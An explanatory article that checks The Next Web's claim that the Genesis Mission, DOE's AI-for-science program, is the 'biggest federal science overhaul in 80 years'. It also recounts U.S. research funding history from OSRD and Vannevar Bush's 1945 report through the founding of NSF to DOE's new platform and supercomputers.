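# Is the Genesis Mission the biggest overhaul of U.S. federal science in 80 years?

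## What did The Next Web say about the Genesis Mission?

The Genesis Mission is a United States government program to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump created it in November 2025, and the Department of Energy (DOE) leads it. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, mainly by linking the government's supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and laboratory instruments into one shared system. On July 22, 2026, the technology news site The Next Web covered the mission in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, and in the headline it called that step the "biggest federal science overhaul in 80 years".

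The Next Web's article is short and mostly relays that week's announcements from Washington. It reported that more than 15 federal agencies had together committed over $5 billion to the mission in research awards, funding, datasets and facilities. Officials had chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. The largest award, $60 million, went to Prometheus, a three-year project that will use AI to help design, license, manufacture and operate nuclear reactors. The article also covered a report that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had just sent to the president, with advice on how the government should distribute research money in general. The trouble with the headline starts with the article covering both a program and a report.

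### Who runs the mission, and with what powers

DOE is one of the government's main science agencies. It owns 17 national laboratories, with supercomputers, particle accelerators and other instruments that outside scientists can use. Contractors operate most of the laboratories. Kratsios (2026), in *Science: A New Golden Age*, put their staff at roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technicians and their funding at about $20 billion a year. The Genesis Mission went to DOE because of these laboratories. *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025), a White House fact sheet from launch day, argued that they already have the data and computing power that AI needs.

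Trump set up the mission by executive order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines as a directive from the president to executive branch officials. Under the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the secretary of energy carries out the mission within DOE and builds the American Science and Security Platform, its shared system of computers, data, models and instruments. The president's science adviser, Kratsios, who also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), has "general leadership" and brings in the other agencies. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs the mission day to day.

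An executive order can tell DOE how to use the money it has, but only Congress can give it more. Trump's order therefore applies "subject to the availability of appropriations". An appropriation is a law that provides money for stated purposes. It gives an agency budget authority, the legal power to sign contracts and award grants that the Treasury must then pay for. Before Congress acts, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews what each agency wants and settles what the president will request. Neither that request nor an agency's pledge to the mission is a new appropriation.

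### Where the "80 years" came from

The 80-year figure goes back to July 1945, when Vannevar Bush, the chief science adviser to Presidents Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman, delivered *Science: The Endless Frontier*, arguing that the federal government should support basic research in peacetime. Kratsios closely modeled his own report (the "Golden Age report") on Bush's. His opening letter to Trump begins with Roosevelt's request to Bush "eighty-one years ago", and a Tech Policy Press critique, *OSTP vision for science is a golden age for corporations*, notes that even the font seems to imitate Bush's.

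OSTP published the Golden Age report on July 21, 2026. *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery*, the White House press release from that day, described it as the "first comprehensive rethinking" of how the country organizes its research since Bush's report more than 80 years earlier. The description was of a document, and OSTP was praising its own work.

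The White House announced the funding a day later in a separate release, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The release does not call the mission the biggest overhaul of federal science in 80 years, though it credits the mission with "a new operating model for American science". In it, Kratsios described the mission as "the next chapter" in a tradition of national mobilizations.

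Officials had not done so at the launch either, and instead compared the mission with famous projects. Trump's order likens it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* describes it as "inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program" and promises a "historic mobilization of resources". Kratsios told reporters that it was the largest marshaling of federal scientific resources since Apollo, Scientific American reported at the time. The Next Web also repeated that comparison, apparently without noticing that it covers far fewer than the 80 years in the headline, since Apollo landed its last crew on the Moon in 1972.

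Confusing the program with the report is understandable, because the same official announced both on consecutive days. In the July 22 release, the White House described the mission as reflecting "core themes" of the report published the day before, and the report recommends that the government "fully fund and expand" the mission.

The Next Web printed three versions of the claim on one page. In the body of the article, it correctly reported that the White House described the report as the first comprehensive rethinking of U.S. science in more than 80 years. The subheading calls the report the "biggest rethink of US science policy in 80 years". The headline applies the claim to $5 billion for AI research instead of the report, and uses "overhaul" instead of "rethink".

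Each change of wording makes the claim stronger. "First since 1945" is true if nobody wrote a comparable review in between, even if the review changed nothing. "Biggest" is true only if no other change to federal science in that period was larger. Calling it an "overhaul" rather than a "rethinking" also means that the system has actually been reorganized, not just reconsidered on paper.

Other writers also used "overhaul", but they applied it to the report. The Indian news agency IANS, in *White House unveils science funding overhaul* (2026), wrote that the administration had "proposed the most extensive overhaul" of American research in more than eight decades. IANS published the story at 7:35 a.m. Indian time on July 22, which was still the evening of July 21 in Washington, before the White House announced the $5 billion. The story makes the same leap from "first" to "most extensive", but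 the word "proposed" keeps it closer to the facts, and it later gives the White House's own phrase correctly. Cobb (2026), in *OSTP Releases "Science: A New Golden Age"*, wrote for a federation of biology societies that the report was "charting" an overhaul.

Two other headlines about the $5 billion, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) and *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026), did not mention an overhaul. The Next Web itself seems to have moved the reference to 80 years from the report to the money.

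### Checking the rest of the article

After the headline, The Next Web's most misleading line is in the summary at the top, which says agencies pledged over $5 billion to the mission, "funding 278 AI-for-science projects". This treats two pots of money as one. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) shows that the 278 projects came from a single call for proposals by DOE alone. The $5 billion is the total committed by more than 15 agencies, and it includes funding opportunities that nobody has yet won. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) reported the two separately.

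The headline's $5 billion is also far more than the funding reported for the call. Klein (2026), in *Inside the DOE Genesis Mission*, a commercial blog post about the call, gave the total as $293.76 million. That figure may have changed, because Klein also reported a ceiling of $16 million per project, yet Prometheus received $60 million. But the total would have had to grow seventeenfold to reach $5 billion. In July, even the 278 were not yet certain of their money, because DOE warned that selection was "not a commitment" to issue an award and that it could still cancel during negotiations.

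The subheading has a different problem. The Next Web wrote there that Kratsios wants funding to go to individual scientists and AI-ready systems "rather than universities", but Kratsios contrasted the individual scientist with "legacy institutions". The article's reading has some basis, since universities are surely among the institutions he had in mind. He complained that American science depends on a narrow set of them, and he wants to rein in indirect costs, the part of a grant that pays for a university's buildings and administration. Yet he also wrote that universities "remain essential" for training scientists and pursuing fundamental questions, and one of his favored tools is a fellowship that a student can carry from one campus to another, which would still pay for work on campuses.

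DOE's project selections also suggest that the program has not, so far, steered money away from universities. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, about 60 percent, while national laboratories lead 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations 4, according to the department. These figures count projects, not dollars, and the largest award, Prometheus, went to a team led by Idaho National Laboratory.

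Most of the other details are accurate, though some are loosely worded. The Next Web said DOE had its highest "response rate" ever, but the record is for the number of responses. Gil had said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that DOE received more than 5,000 unique proposals, about two and a half times as many as for its next largest call. The Next Web also described a "funding shift" meant to reshape roughly $200 billion a year in federal research spending. That figure is about right for the whole federal research portfolio, but no such shift had taken place.

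OSTP and OMB had issued a memorandum, annexed to the Golden Age report, that tells agencies what to put in their budget requests for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. Each agency with at least $3 billion in research budget authority for fiscal 2026 also had 90 days to submit an action plan for running its grants. The plan should cover how the agency spends its 2026 and 2027 money. Kratsios and the OMB director, Russell Vought, phrase many of the instructions as suggestions, using wording such as "should consider" and "are encouraged to."

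### The mission's first year in dates

- **November 24, 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14363, which creates the mission.
- **December 18, 2025:** DOE announces agreements with 24 organizations, including AI companies, chipmakers and cloud providers.
- **March 17, 2026:** DOE opens the call for proposals that will produce the 278 projects.
- **Early June 2026:** DOE and Japan agree on a $1 billion partnership, the mission's first major step abroad, Axios reports.
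- **July 21, 2026:** OSTP publishes the Golden Age report and, with OMB, the memorandum for fiscal 2028.
- **July 22, 2026:** The White House announces more than $5 billion in commitments, DOE names the 278 projects, and The Next Web publishes its article.
- **October 8, 2026:** DOE adds 12 Phase II awards (large grants for full teams) worth $159 million and six Phase I awards (small grants for first tests). In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for AI, officials count 297 projects for the first year. The same day DOE starts a pilot of "golden tickets", which give reviewers more freedom to back risky ideas, and an initiative in metascience, the study of how science itself works, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden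 Age of American Science* (2026).
- **October 19, 2026:** The 90 days for the agencies' action plans run out.
- **November 23, 2026:** A year in, Congress has still not passed an appropriation for the mission for fiscal 2027. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for work related to the mission. DOE is running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11.

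### What would count as the biggest overhaul

The Next Web did not give a measure for "biggest." The easiest to calculate is how much money Congress or the agencies have shifted from old purposes to new ones, compared with the roughly $200 billion that the government spends on research each year. The $5 billion pledged would be 2.5 percent of that, even if agencies spent it all in one year. Relabeled money should not count as shifted, and that distinction matters for this mission. Kratsios told a House committee that the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies while overall research funding falls in 2027, Kovac reported. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission, Zhang (2026) noted in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

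Overhauls can also be compared by the institutions they create or abolish, and by this measure durability matters as much as size. The National Science Foundation, which Kratsios traces to Bush's report, has lasted for decades. A program that rests on an executive order is more fragile, because the next president can revoke the order. Gil told Axios that for the work to last, Congress must put more money into research and pass a bipartisan law that codifies the mission.

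The last yardstick is change in who chooses research and who performs it. For most federal grants to universities, other scientists in the field judge the proposals (peer review), and university teams do the work. Agencies could keep their names and budgets while political appointees, program managers or single reviewers with golden tickets took over the choosing, or while companies and national laboratories took over the work. Such a change might cost almost nothing and would barely show up in a count of dollars or agencies.

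## How has the U.S. government funded science since 1945?

Most federal research money reaches scientists through contracts and grants that agencies sign with universities, companies and laboratory operators. Officials worked out the basic form of these agreements during the Second World War, before Bush wrote his 1945 report. Several agencies kept using them after the war, while Congress spent five years arguing about Bush's plan. The postwar system is therefore only partly the one he proposed.

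### Research by contract during the war

Before 1940, the government paid outside scientists for very little research, except in agriculture. In June 1940, with France collapsing, Vannevar Bush took President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a committee of civilian scientists to work on new weapons. Bush was then president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organization. Roosevelt agreed, and a year later he expanded the committee into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine.

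The committee started with eight members and no laboratories. It decided at its first meeting to hire universities and companies instead of doing the research itself. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, call this a radical move for its time. OSRD later spent more than $536 million (more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars) on over 2,500 contracts.

Nearly every contract was meant to solve a particular wartime problem. On the weapons side, OSRD's scientists usually chose the problems with military officers and then looked for a laboratory that could start quickly. The contract stated the objective in general terms and set a date for a final report, but left the method to the researchers. It might run for only six months, on the understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work went well. Some projects began before their contracts were finished. The Massachusetts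 Institute of Technology (MIT), for example, opened its radar laboratory in November 1940, several months early. The laboratory began with about 20 scientists and grew to nearly 4,000 people.

For medical research, by contrast, laboratories sent in their own proposals, and committees with hundreds of leading researchers gave each one a letter grade. OSRD usually followed their advice. According to Gross and Sampat, this was the first large and sustained use of peer review in medical research.

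To persuade institutions to put their own work aside, OSRD also reimbursed them for overhead as well as a project's direct expenses. This was new, and it is the origin of today's indirect costs. Patents were harder to settle because OSRD at first wanted the power to decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. It then offered many contractors the first right to patent what they invented, while the government received a free license for military use. The government generally kept control of patents from medical research and the big university laboratories.

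This was almost all applied research, which aims at a practical use, rather than basic research, which aims to understand nature. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of OSRD's leaders, later wrote that the time for basic research is before a crisis. Even directed work could fail. OSRD backed two ways of making penicillin. Growing it from mold succeeded, and American output rose from 425 million units a month in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. Another agency, the War Production Board, handled much of the scale-up. Chemical synthesis did not work in time for the war.

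The money went to a small number of places. Blevins (2025), in *NSF and Postwar US Science*, lists MIT, Caltech, Harvard and Columbia as the four largest recipients, and Gross and Sampat found that ten states received 90 percent of the spending. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) traced the inventions OSRD funded and found that its contracts helped create clusters of technology companies whose advantage lasted until at least the 1970s.

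### The Manhattan Project

OSRD also ran the early research on the atomic bomb. It signed more than 100 contracts worth $19 million for research on nuclear fission. It supported five methods of making bomb material at the same time because nobody knew which would work on a large scale. In December 1942 a team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, but its reactor would have needed to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

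The main problem in fission work was industrial by May 1, 1943, when the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) handed the work to the Army's Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves turned the research groups into an engineering and production effort and hired industrial companies to run the plants. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, roughly four times the cost of all OSRD's work.

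Politicians who want a wartime effort for a new problem usually mention the Manhattan Project, as Trump did in his order for the Genesis Mission. Gross and Sampat think OSRD is often the better comparison, because it managed dozens of programs in different fields, while the Manhattan Project took over one of them after OSRD established the basic science. They also warn against copying either too freely. In 1940 the government had almost no system for funding outside research, and scientists accepted central direction because their friends and relatives were at war.

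### What Bush asked for

In November 1944 Roosevelt asked Bush how the country could use OSRD's experience in peacetime. Roosevelt died before Bush finished his report, so it went to President Truman. Bush had just run the largest program of directed research the country had seen, but he recommended giving scientists much more freedom in peacetime. In *Science—the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), he wrote that progress comes from "the free play of free intellects, working on subjects of their own choice", and he wanted the government to remove the rigid controls it had imposed during the war.

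Bush argued that new products, weapons and medicines depend on general knowledge of nature, which he called "scientific capital". He thought nobody could predict which investigations would produce the useful knowledge, since many important discoveries come from experiments that had quite different purposes. He concluded that a government that wants practical results should support basic research in many fields and let scientists follow their curiosity.

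Bush thought basic research belonged mainly in universities and research institutes. He argued that companies would not pay for enough of it because it is "essentially noncommercial", and that government departments were under pressure to show results. But the universities were short of money. By Bush's figures, industry and government spent about nine times as much on research in 1940 as universities and research institutes did, up from less than six times in 1930. He added that the country could no longer count on "ravaged Europe" for its basic science.

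His remedy was a single new agency, the National Research Foundation. The president would appoint about nine unpaid members from outside government, and they would choose the director. Five divisions would cover medicine, the natural sciences, defense, scholarships and publications. The foundation would follow five principles, which Bush called the "Five Fundamentals":

1. Funding should be stable for years at a time, so that scientists can take on long projects.
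2. The people who run the agency should be citizens who understand research and education, chosen only for their interest and ability.
3. The agency should support research outside the government and operate no laboratories of its own.
4. Universities and institutes should keep control of their policies, their staff, and the method and scope of their research.
5. The agency should answer to the president and Congress for how it distributes the money.

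Bush called the fourth principle "of the utmost importance", but the fifth matters too. He accepted government supervision of the money, including audits and budgets, and he wanted the foundation to choose which institutions to fund. He also left the existing research bureaus in departments such as Agriculture and Interior where they were.

The plan was modest by later standards. Bush estimated that after about five years the government could usefully spend $20 million a year on medical research and $50 million on other research outside the military. Another $30 million would pay for 24,000 undergraduate scholarships and 900 graduate fellowships. Recipients would join a "National Science Reserve" that the government could call on in a war or other emergency.

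### The dispute with Senator Kilgore

Bush's rival Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, had already introduced bills in 1942 and 1943 for a federal office that would fund research, conduct some itself and coordinate the rest, including private research. Bush sent Kilgore a 12-page letter objecting to the second bill, which he thought put military preparedness ahead of knowledge.

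Without consulting Kilgore, Bush then arranged for another Democratic senator, Warren Magnuson of Washington, to introduce a bill that OSRD staff had drafted based on Bush's report. Magnuson introduced it on July 19, 1945, the day the White House released the report, according to a National Science Foundation history. Kilgore reportedly felt "double-crossed" and submitted a new bill of his own the following Monday. *The Debate Over Postwar Research Policy, 1942-1945* (1975), by the historian Daniel Kevles, is subtitled "A Political Interpretation" of Bush's report. The timing alone justifies a political reading, because Bush was trying to defeat Kilgore's plan as well as make a general case for science.

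The two men disagreed about most of the design, and Congress eventually split the difference:

| Issue | Bush | Kilgore | Law of 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of director | By the foundation's members | By the president | By the president |
| Type of research | Mainly basic | Basic and applied | Basic |
| Distribution of money | By scientific merit | Spread across the country | No quotas, but a goal of avoiding "undue concentration" |
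| Patents from funded research | Usually the institution's, with a free license for the government | The government's | Terms to protect both the public and the institution |
| Social sciences | Left out | Included | Not named, but allowed under "other sciences" |

Kilgore had good reason to raise geography, because a few universities had received most of OSRD's money. Bush recognized the problem and wanted to build up weaker medical schools, especially in regions with no strong research. But a system that rewards proven ability tends to favor places that already have good laboratories, and Bush offered no general rule to prevent that.

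The hardest question was how much control politicians should have over the agency. *To reshape federal science funding lawmakers should look to the past*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, sums up Bush's position as "support without control." Scientists would run the agency, and politicians could not steer research toward quick practical results. Kilgore and his allies saw this as rule by an elite. The historian Jessica Wang, quoted in JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace*, writes that left-leaning scientists supported presidential control because they wanted the agency's goals to come from voters.

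In 1947 Congress passed S. 526, a bill that put 24 part-time members in charge of a science foundation. They had to meet only once a year and would choose nine of themselves as an executive committee, which would normally appoint the director. Truman refused to sign the bill. In his memorandum of August 6, he wrote that the arrangement implied "a distinct lack of faith in democratic processes" (Truman Library, 1947). The Constitution made him responsible for carrying out the law, but two layers of part-time boards would stand between him and the director.

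Truman also objected that most of the 24 members would work for institutions that could apply for the foundation's grants, a concern that still comes up in debates about peer review. He thought this would create suspicions of favoritism even if every member was honest. He was happy for scientists to give advice, but he wanted full-time officials to make the decisions and be accountable for them.

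Three years later, on May 10, 1950, Truman signed a compromise law that created the National Science Foundation (NSF). The president appoints the NSF's director, and a 24-member National Science Board shares in planning and decisions. In his signing statement (Truman Library, 1950), Truman called the NSF's creation "a major landmark in the history of science in the United States."

### What Congress left out

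NSF differs from the agency Bush described, but it kept his basic purpose and much of his approach. It pays for basic research at universities, awards fellowships and relies heavily on scientists' advice.

The biggest part of Bush's plan to be left out was a single agency for medicine, the natural sciences and long-range military research. He wanted them together because he considered science "fundamentally a unitary thing" and thought that separate agencies would slow it down. The military and medical parts stayed elsewhere. Bush also lost the argument over the director. Congress did not create his National Science Reserve, and NSF began its education program in 1952 with graduate fellowships instead of the thousands of undergraduate scholarships Bush had proposed. Congress still decides NSF's budget every year, so the agency has never had the guaranteed long-term funding that he put first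 among his principles.

Bush had also complained that "we have no national policy for science" and wanted the foundation to write one. The law gave NSF that duty, but its first director, Alan Waterman, largely avoided it. The Bureau of the Budget, OMB's predecessor, hoped that NSF would evaluate other agencies' research and eliminate duplication. According to Blevins, Waterman and the board resisted, arguing that a new agency had no legal authority to direct older and larger agencies. Waterman also believed that good science policy had to grow out of scientists' experience and could not simply be announced by officials.

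NSF was also tiny. Bush had suggested that his foundation could spend up to $5 million on medicine and about $10 million on other research in its first year, but Congress gave NSF $225,000. The outbreak of the Korean War and competition from other agencies helped keep the budget small. In fiscal 1959, after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, an alarmed Congress nearly tripled NSF's budget, which passed $100 million for the first time.

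### Who paid for research instead

Former NSF director France Córdova writes in her foreword to the 75th anniversary edition of Bush's report that Congress's five-year delay in creating the NSF let other agencies expand, particularly the Office of Naval Research, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

Congress set up the Office of Naval Research in 1946, and it quickly became an important sponsor of basic research at universities. It had the money to fund this work and could justify it as useful to the Navy in the long run. Waterman was its first chief scientist before he moved to NSF, and he brought some of the office's experience with him.

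NIH had existed since 1930, but before the war its budget was small and went mostly to its own laboratories. When OSRD closed, NIH took over unfinished medical research contracts, then built a large program of grants to universities and medical schools. It became the main federal sponsor of medical research, the role Bush had intended for one of his five divisions.

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, and at the start of 1947 the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's bomb plants and laboratories from the Army. They included Los Alamos in New Mexico, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne near Chicago. Argonne had grown out of the team behind the first chain reaction. These were among the first national laboratories. The commission kept the wartime practice of hiring universities and companies to run them, so most of the people there worked for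 contractors rather than the government. DOE took over the laboratories in the 1970s and kept this arrangement.

Bush did not want his foundation to operate laboratories like these, and he thought that basic research suffered inside an agency with other urgent work. The Atomic Energy Commission had such work, since it made nuclear weapons, but it also built large machines for basic physics that no single university could afford. The Genesis Mission therefore relies on laboratories that owe more to the Manhattan Project than to Bush's plan.

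According to Blevins, the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for 90 percent of the $1 billion federal research budget in 1949–50. NSF's first appropriation would have been about 0.02 percent of that budget. Much of the billion went to developing weapons, so the comparison is a poor measure of basic research alone. Still, the war had moved far more money than Bush's report did, and the laws that followed the war had created larger organizations, so the report is a poor starting point for measuring money or agencies. Its influence is easier to see in the rules for ordinary university grants.

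### How an ordinary university grant works

Suppose a chemist at a state university wants to study a new kind of catalyst. No federal agency has asked for this study, though one may have announced that it funds research in that area. The chemist writes a proposal that explains the question, the method, the earlier work and the cost. Because the university is the formal applicant, it checks the budget and submits the proposal.

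At the agency, a program officer sends the proposal to other chemists for peer review. NSF's two main methods, both in use since the 1950s, are written opinions that reviewers send in and panels that meet to compare a group of proposals. Reviewers judge whether the idea is important, whether the plan could work and whether the chemist has the skill and equipment to carry it out. At NIH, a panel of outside scientists scores the proposals, and a separate advisory council then reviews them.

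Peer review is usually advisory. The program officer may recommend a proposal with slightly lower ratings because it fills a gap or supports a younger scientist, and a more senior official approves the award. This arrangement is close to what Truman wanted in 1947. But proposals with poor reviews rarely win funding, so scientists have a great deal of influence over what others in their field can study. Peer review is one of the steps the Golden Age report proposes to change.

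If the proposal succeeds, the award goes to the university. The university hires the staff, keeps the accounts and is responsible for following federal rules, while the chemist directs the research. This arrangement fits Bush's fourth principle. It also means that a scientist who moves to another university can take the grant only if both universities and the agency agree.

The budget starts with direct costs, which are for the project alone, such as the chemist's assistants, chemicals and travel. To cover indirect costs, universities have traditionally negotiated a rate with the government and added that percentage of the direct costs to the budget. With $600,000 in direct costs and a 50 percent rate, the university would receive another $300,000, making indirect costs a third of the $900,000 total. The share is often lower because universities don't apply the rate to some expenses, such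 as major equipment.

Bush wanted his foundation, like OSRD, to pay the actual cost of research with no profit for the institution. Universities and the government have argued ever since about how to calculate that cost, because it is hard to determine how much a shared library or an old building costs a chemistry project.

The chemist then does the research, sends the agency regular reports and publishes the results in a scientific journal, normally without needing the agency's approval. The chemist hasn't broken any promise if the experiment fails or leads to a different question, because the government paid for an investigation, not a working catalyst. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, the university can usually own the patent on any invention, while the government keeps a free license, which is close to what Bush had proposed. A chemist who wants to continue has to submit another proposal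 for review.

Congress sets the budget, the agency divides it among fields, other scientists judge the proposals, and the applicant chooses the research question. A scientist at a national laboratory may have just as much freedom day to day, but more often works on a program that the Department of Energy has planned.

### Did Bush believe in the linear model?

Critics of the postwar system often trace it to a simple theory of innovation called the "linear model", in which basic research produces new knowledge, applied research finds a use for it, and development turns that use into a product. For example, a physicist might explain how light interacts with atoms, an engineer might use the explanation to design a laser, and a company might then build the laser into a machine. If innovation always worked this way, the government could pay for basic research and leave most of the rest to industry.

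In the Golden Age report, Kratsios attributes the linear model to Bush and says it "no longer holds". Historians had already reached that conclusion. Engineers built working steam engines before scientists developed thermodynamics, the theory that explains them, and practical work often raises questions that basic scientists then take up. In the essay *A better mythology for science?*, Pirtle (2026), a science policy researcher and former government engineer, quotes the economist Nathan Rosenberg, who said in 1991 that "everyone knows the linear model is dead".

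It is less clear whether Bush held the linear model. Backhouse and Maas list this among the questions historians have studied in the large literature on his report. Bush never used the phrase "linear model" or set out the stages as a formal theory, and the historian David Edgerton argued in 2004 that the model "did not exist". As Pirtle explains, however, Edgerton accepts that Bush used a related picture, in which basic science fills a reservoir that practical work draws on. Another scholar, Benoît Godin, thought he and Edgerton agreed on the substance and differed mostly over the word "model".

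The critics can find plenty of support in Bush's text. He called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress" and wrote that new products rest on principles developed "in the purest realms of science". He also divided the work much as in the model, with universities doing basic research and industry applying it.

But Bush did not think that basic research led automatically to products. He wrote that it might not completely answer any one practical problem, and that some small companies never benefited from it. He wanted his proposed foundation to find better ways of moving research into industry. He also credited the government's coordination of penicillin's development with getting the drug to the troops quickly, which suggests he thought discovery alone was not enough.

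Bush is probably best read as believing that basic research was necessary for technological progress in the long run, but not sufficient. This claim is weaker than the linear model and harder to abandon, though still open to dispute, since the steam engine is an awkward case for the view that science has to come first. Pirtle points out that Kratsios himself returns to the claim in the conclusion of the Golden Age report, where he describes science as "the pool of knowledge that underlies our technological pursuit".

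## What is the Energy Department building?

DOE is building the American Science and Security Platform, which would let scientists use its laboratories' equipment and data through one login. The laboratories already had many of the parts. The new parts are mostly the software that connects them, along with four supercomputers and some AI models designed for science. By late November 2026, one of the four supercomputers was running and DOE had opened parts of the platform to research teams, but much of the platform was unfinished.

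### What the order requires

Under Executive Order 14363, as printed in the Federal Register, the secretary of energy must provide six things through the platform, as far as is practicable:

1. Supercomputers and secure cloud computing that can train and run large AI models.
2. AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps, such as searching through possible designs and evaluating the results of experiments.
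3. Other computational tools, including simulations and design software.
4. Foundation models for particular sciences. A foundation model learns from a broad range of data and can then do many different tasks.
5. Secure access to data, including the government's own, openly available data, data that companies own, and synthetic data that DOE's computers generate.
6. Equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing.

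Gil runs the mission day to day, but scientists from the laboratories lead the technical work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California lists its own Brian Spears as technical director and Rick Stevens of Argonne as his deputy (LLNL, 2026).

Kratsios has a wider role than Gil but less direct power. He coordinates the other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, issues guidance and reviews the list of problems the mission will work on. But Trump's order leaves each agency's legal authority and OMB's control of budget proposals intact. Kratsios can press NIH to share data or pay for a project, for example, but the order does not let him take over its grants.

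The phrase "subject to available appropriations", or a close variant, appears seven times in the order's ten pages. It applies to the first demonstration of the platform, other agencies' use of it, and the planned prizes and fellowships. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the order cannot create new legal authority either. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood noticed that Trump told DOE to "identify" computers for the mission, not buy them.

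The order sets stricter rules for outsiders on security than on ownership. DOE must vet everyone who wants to use the platform, apply "uniform and stringent" controls to data, and enforce the laws on classified information, privacy and exports. For intellectual property, the order only requires the secretary to write clear policies on who owns and licenses inventions, how to protect trade secrets, and how to bring results to market. Those policies must cover discoveries from AI-directed experiments, which is hard because a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor under American patent law.

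### Did DOE meet the deadlines?

Trump set a tight schedule, which ran from November 24, 2025:

| Deadline | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (January 23, 2026) | DOE sends Kratsios at least 20 national challenges | DOE chose 26 |
| 30 days after that | Kratsios and other agencies develop a longer list | White House announced it on July 22 |
| 90 days (February 22) | DOE identifies available computers, storage and networks | Internal task |
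| 120 days (March 24) | DOE picks its first data and models, and plans how to add other organizations' data | Internal task |
| 240 days (July 22) | DOE reviews robotic laboratories and production sites | Internal task |
| 270 days (August 21) | DOE seeks to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | DOE showed a video on July 22 |
| One year (November 24) | DOE reports to the president on progress | Internal task |

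DOE easily passed the minimum of 20 challenges. It was supposed to send the list privately to Kratsios, so outsiders can't easily tell whether he got it on time, but DOE was inviting proposals on the challenges by March 17. The longer list, from all the agencies, looks late. Even if DOE used its full 60 days, Kratsios should have had that list by about February 22. The White House announced one five months later, though he may have had a draft much earlier.

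The order does not require DOE to publish the four internal tasks, so there is no easy way to check them.

The 270-day deadline matters most because it was the first test of whether the platform worked. DOE showed the platform to an audience in Washington 30 days early. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026), the demonstration came after "several delays and false starts" and was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some attendees. DOE can probably claim it met the deadline, since it only had to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability. A live trial by an outside team working on one of the challenges would have been much better evidence that the platform worked.

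### Four supercomputers

The mission's new supercomputers are Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge, and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne. All four are meant for AI as well as traditional simulations.

Lux, the one already running, is a "modest" machine by Lockwood's description, with about 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in AI training. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) reported that Lux entered the November 2026 TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place. The ranking is only a rough guide to how useful Lux will be for AI, because the TOP500 test uses more precise arithmetic than most AI training needs. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) reported that Lux opened to users that month as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer, for work ranging from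 nuclear fusion to weather prediction.

Discovery will be much more powerful, but it was still being prepared in July. UDaily's *UD team tapped to push next-gen supercomputer to its limits* (2026) describes a University of Delaware team joining that effort the same month. Lux and Discovery both use AMD chips and are part of a single $1 billion deal between AMD and DOE.

Equinox and Solstice will use Nvidia chips, and Equinox will be about the size of Lux. Lockwood lists both as planned and gives no price for either. If Lux was the mission's first supercomputer to open, neither was in service before late November.

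### The American Science Cloud

DOE's laboratories have shared a fast network for years, but a scientist who wants to use several of them still faces a lot of administration. In Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026), Inder Monga, who runs that network, says the 17 laboratories and 28 user facilities (sites where outside scientists can book time) have "dozens of different login systems and interfaces". The American Science Cloud, for which Monga is deputy project lead, is DOE's attempt to fix this.

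The cloud has a common identity system, so one laboratory can accept a login from another institution. It also has shared services for finding data, running models, booking computer time and moving files. According to slides from the American Science Cloud project, the designers want all of this to work through one programming interface, a standard set of commands that software can send to any laboratory. An AI agent could then start a simulation at Oak Ridge and fetch data from Berkeley without a person having to learn both systems.

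The people building the platform treated single login as a central problem. Gina Tourassi, who leads computing at Oak Ridge, told FedScoop that it was an administrative challenge as well as a technical one. The laboratories have different operators, and each laboratory has to trust another institution's check of a user's identity.

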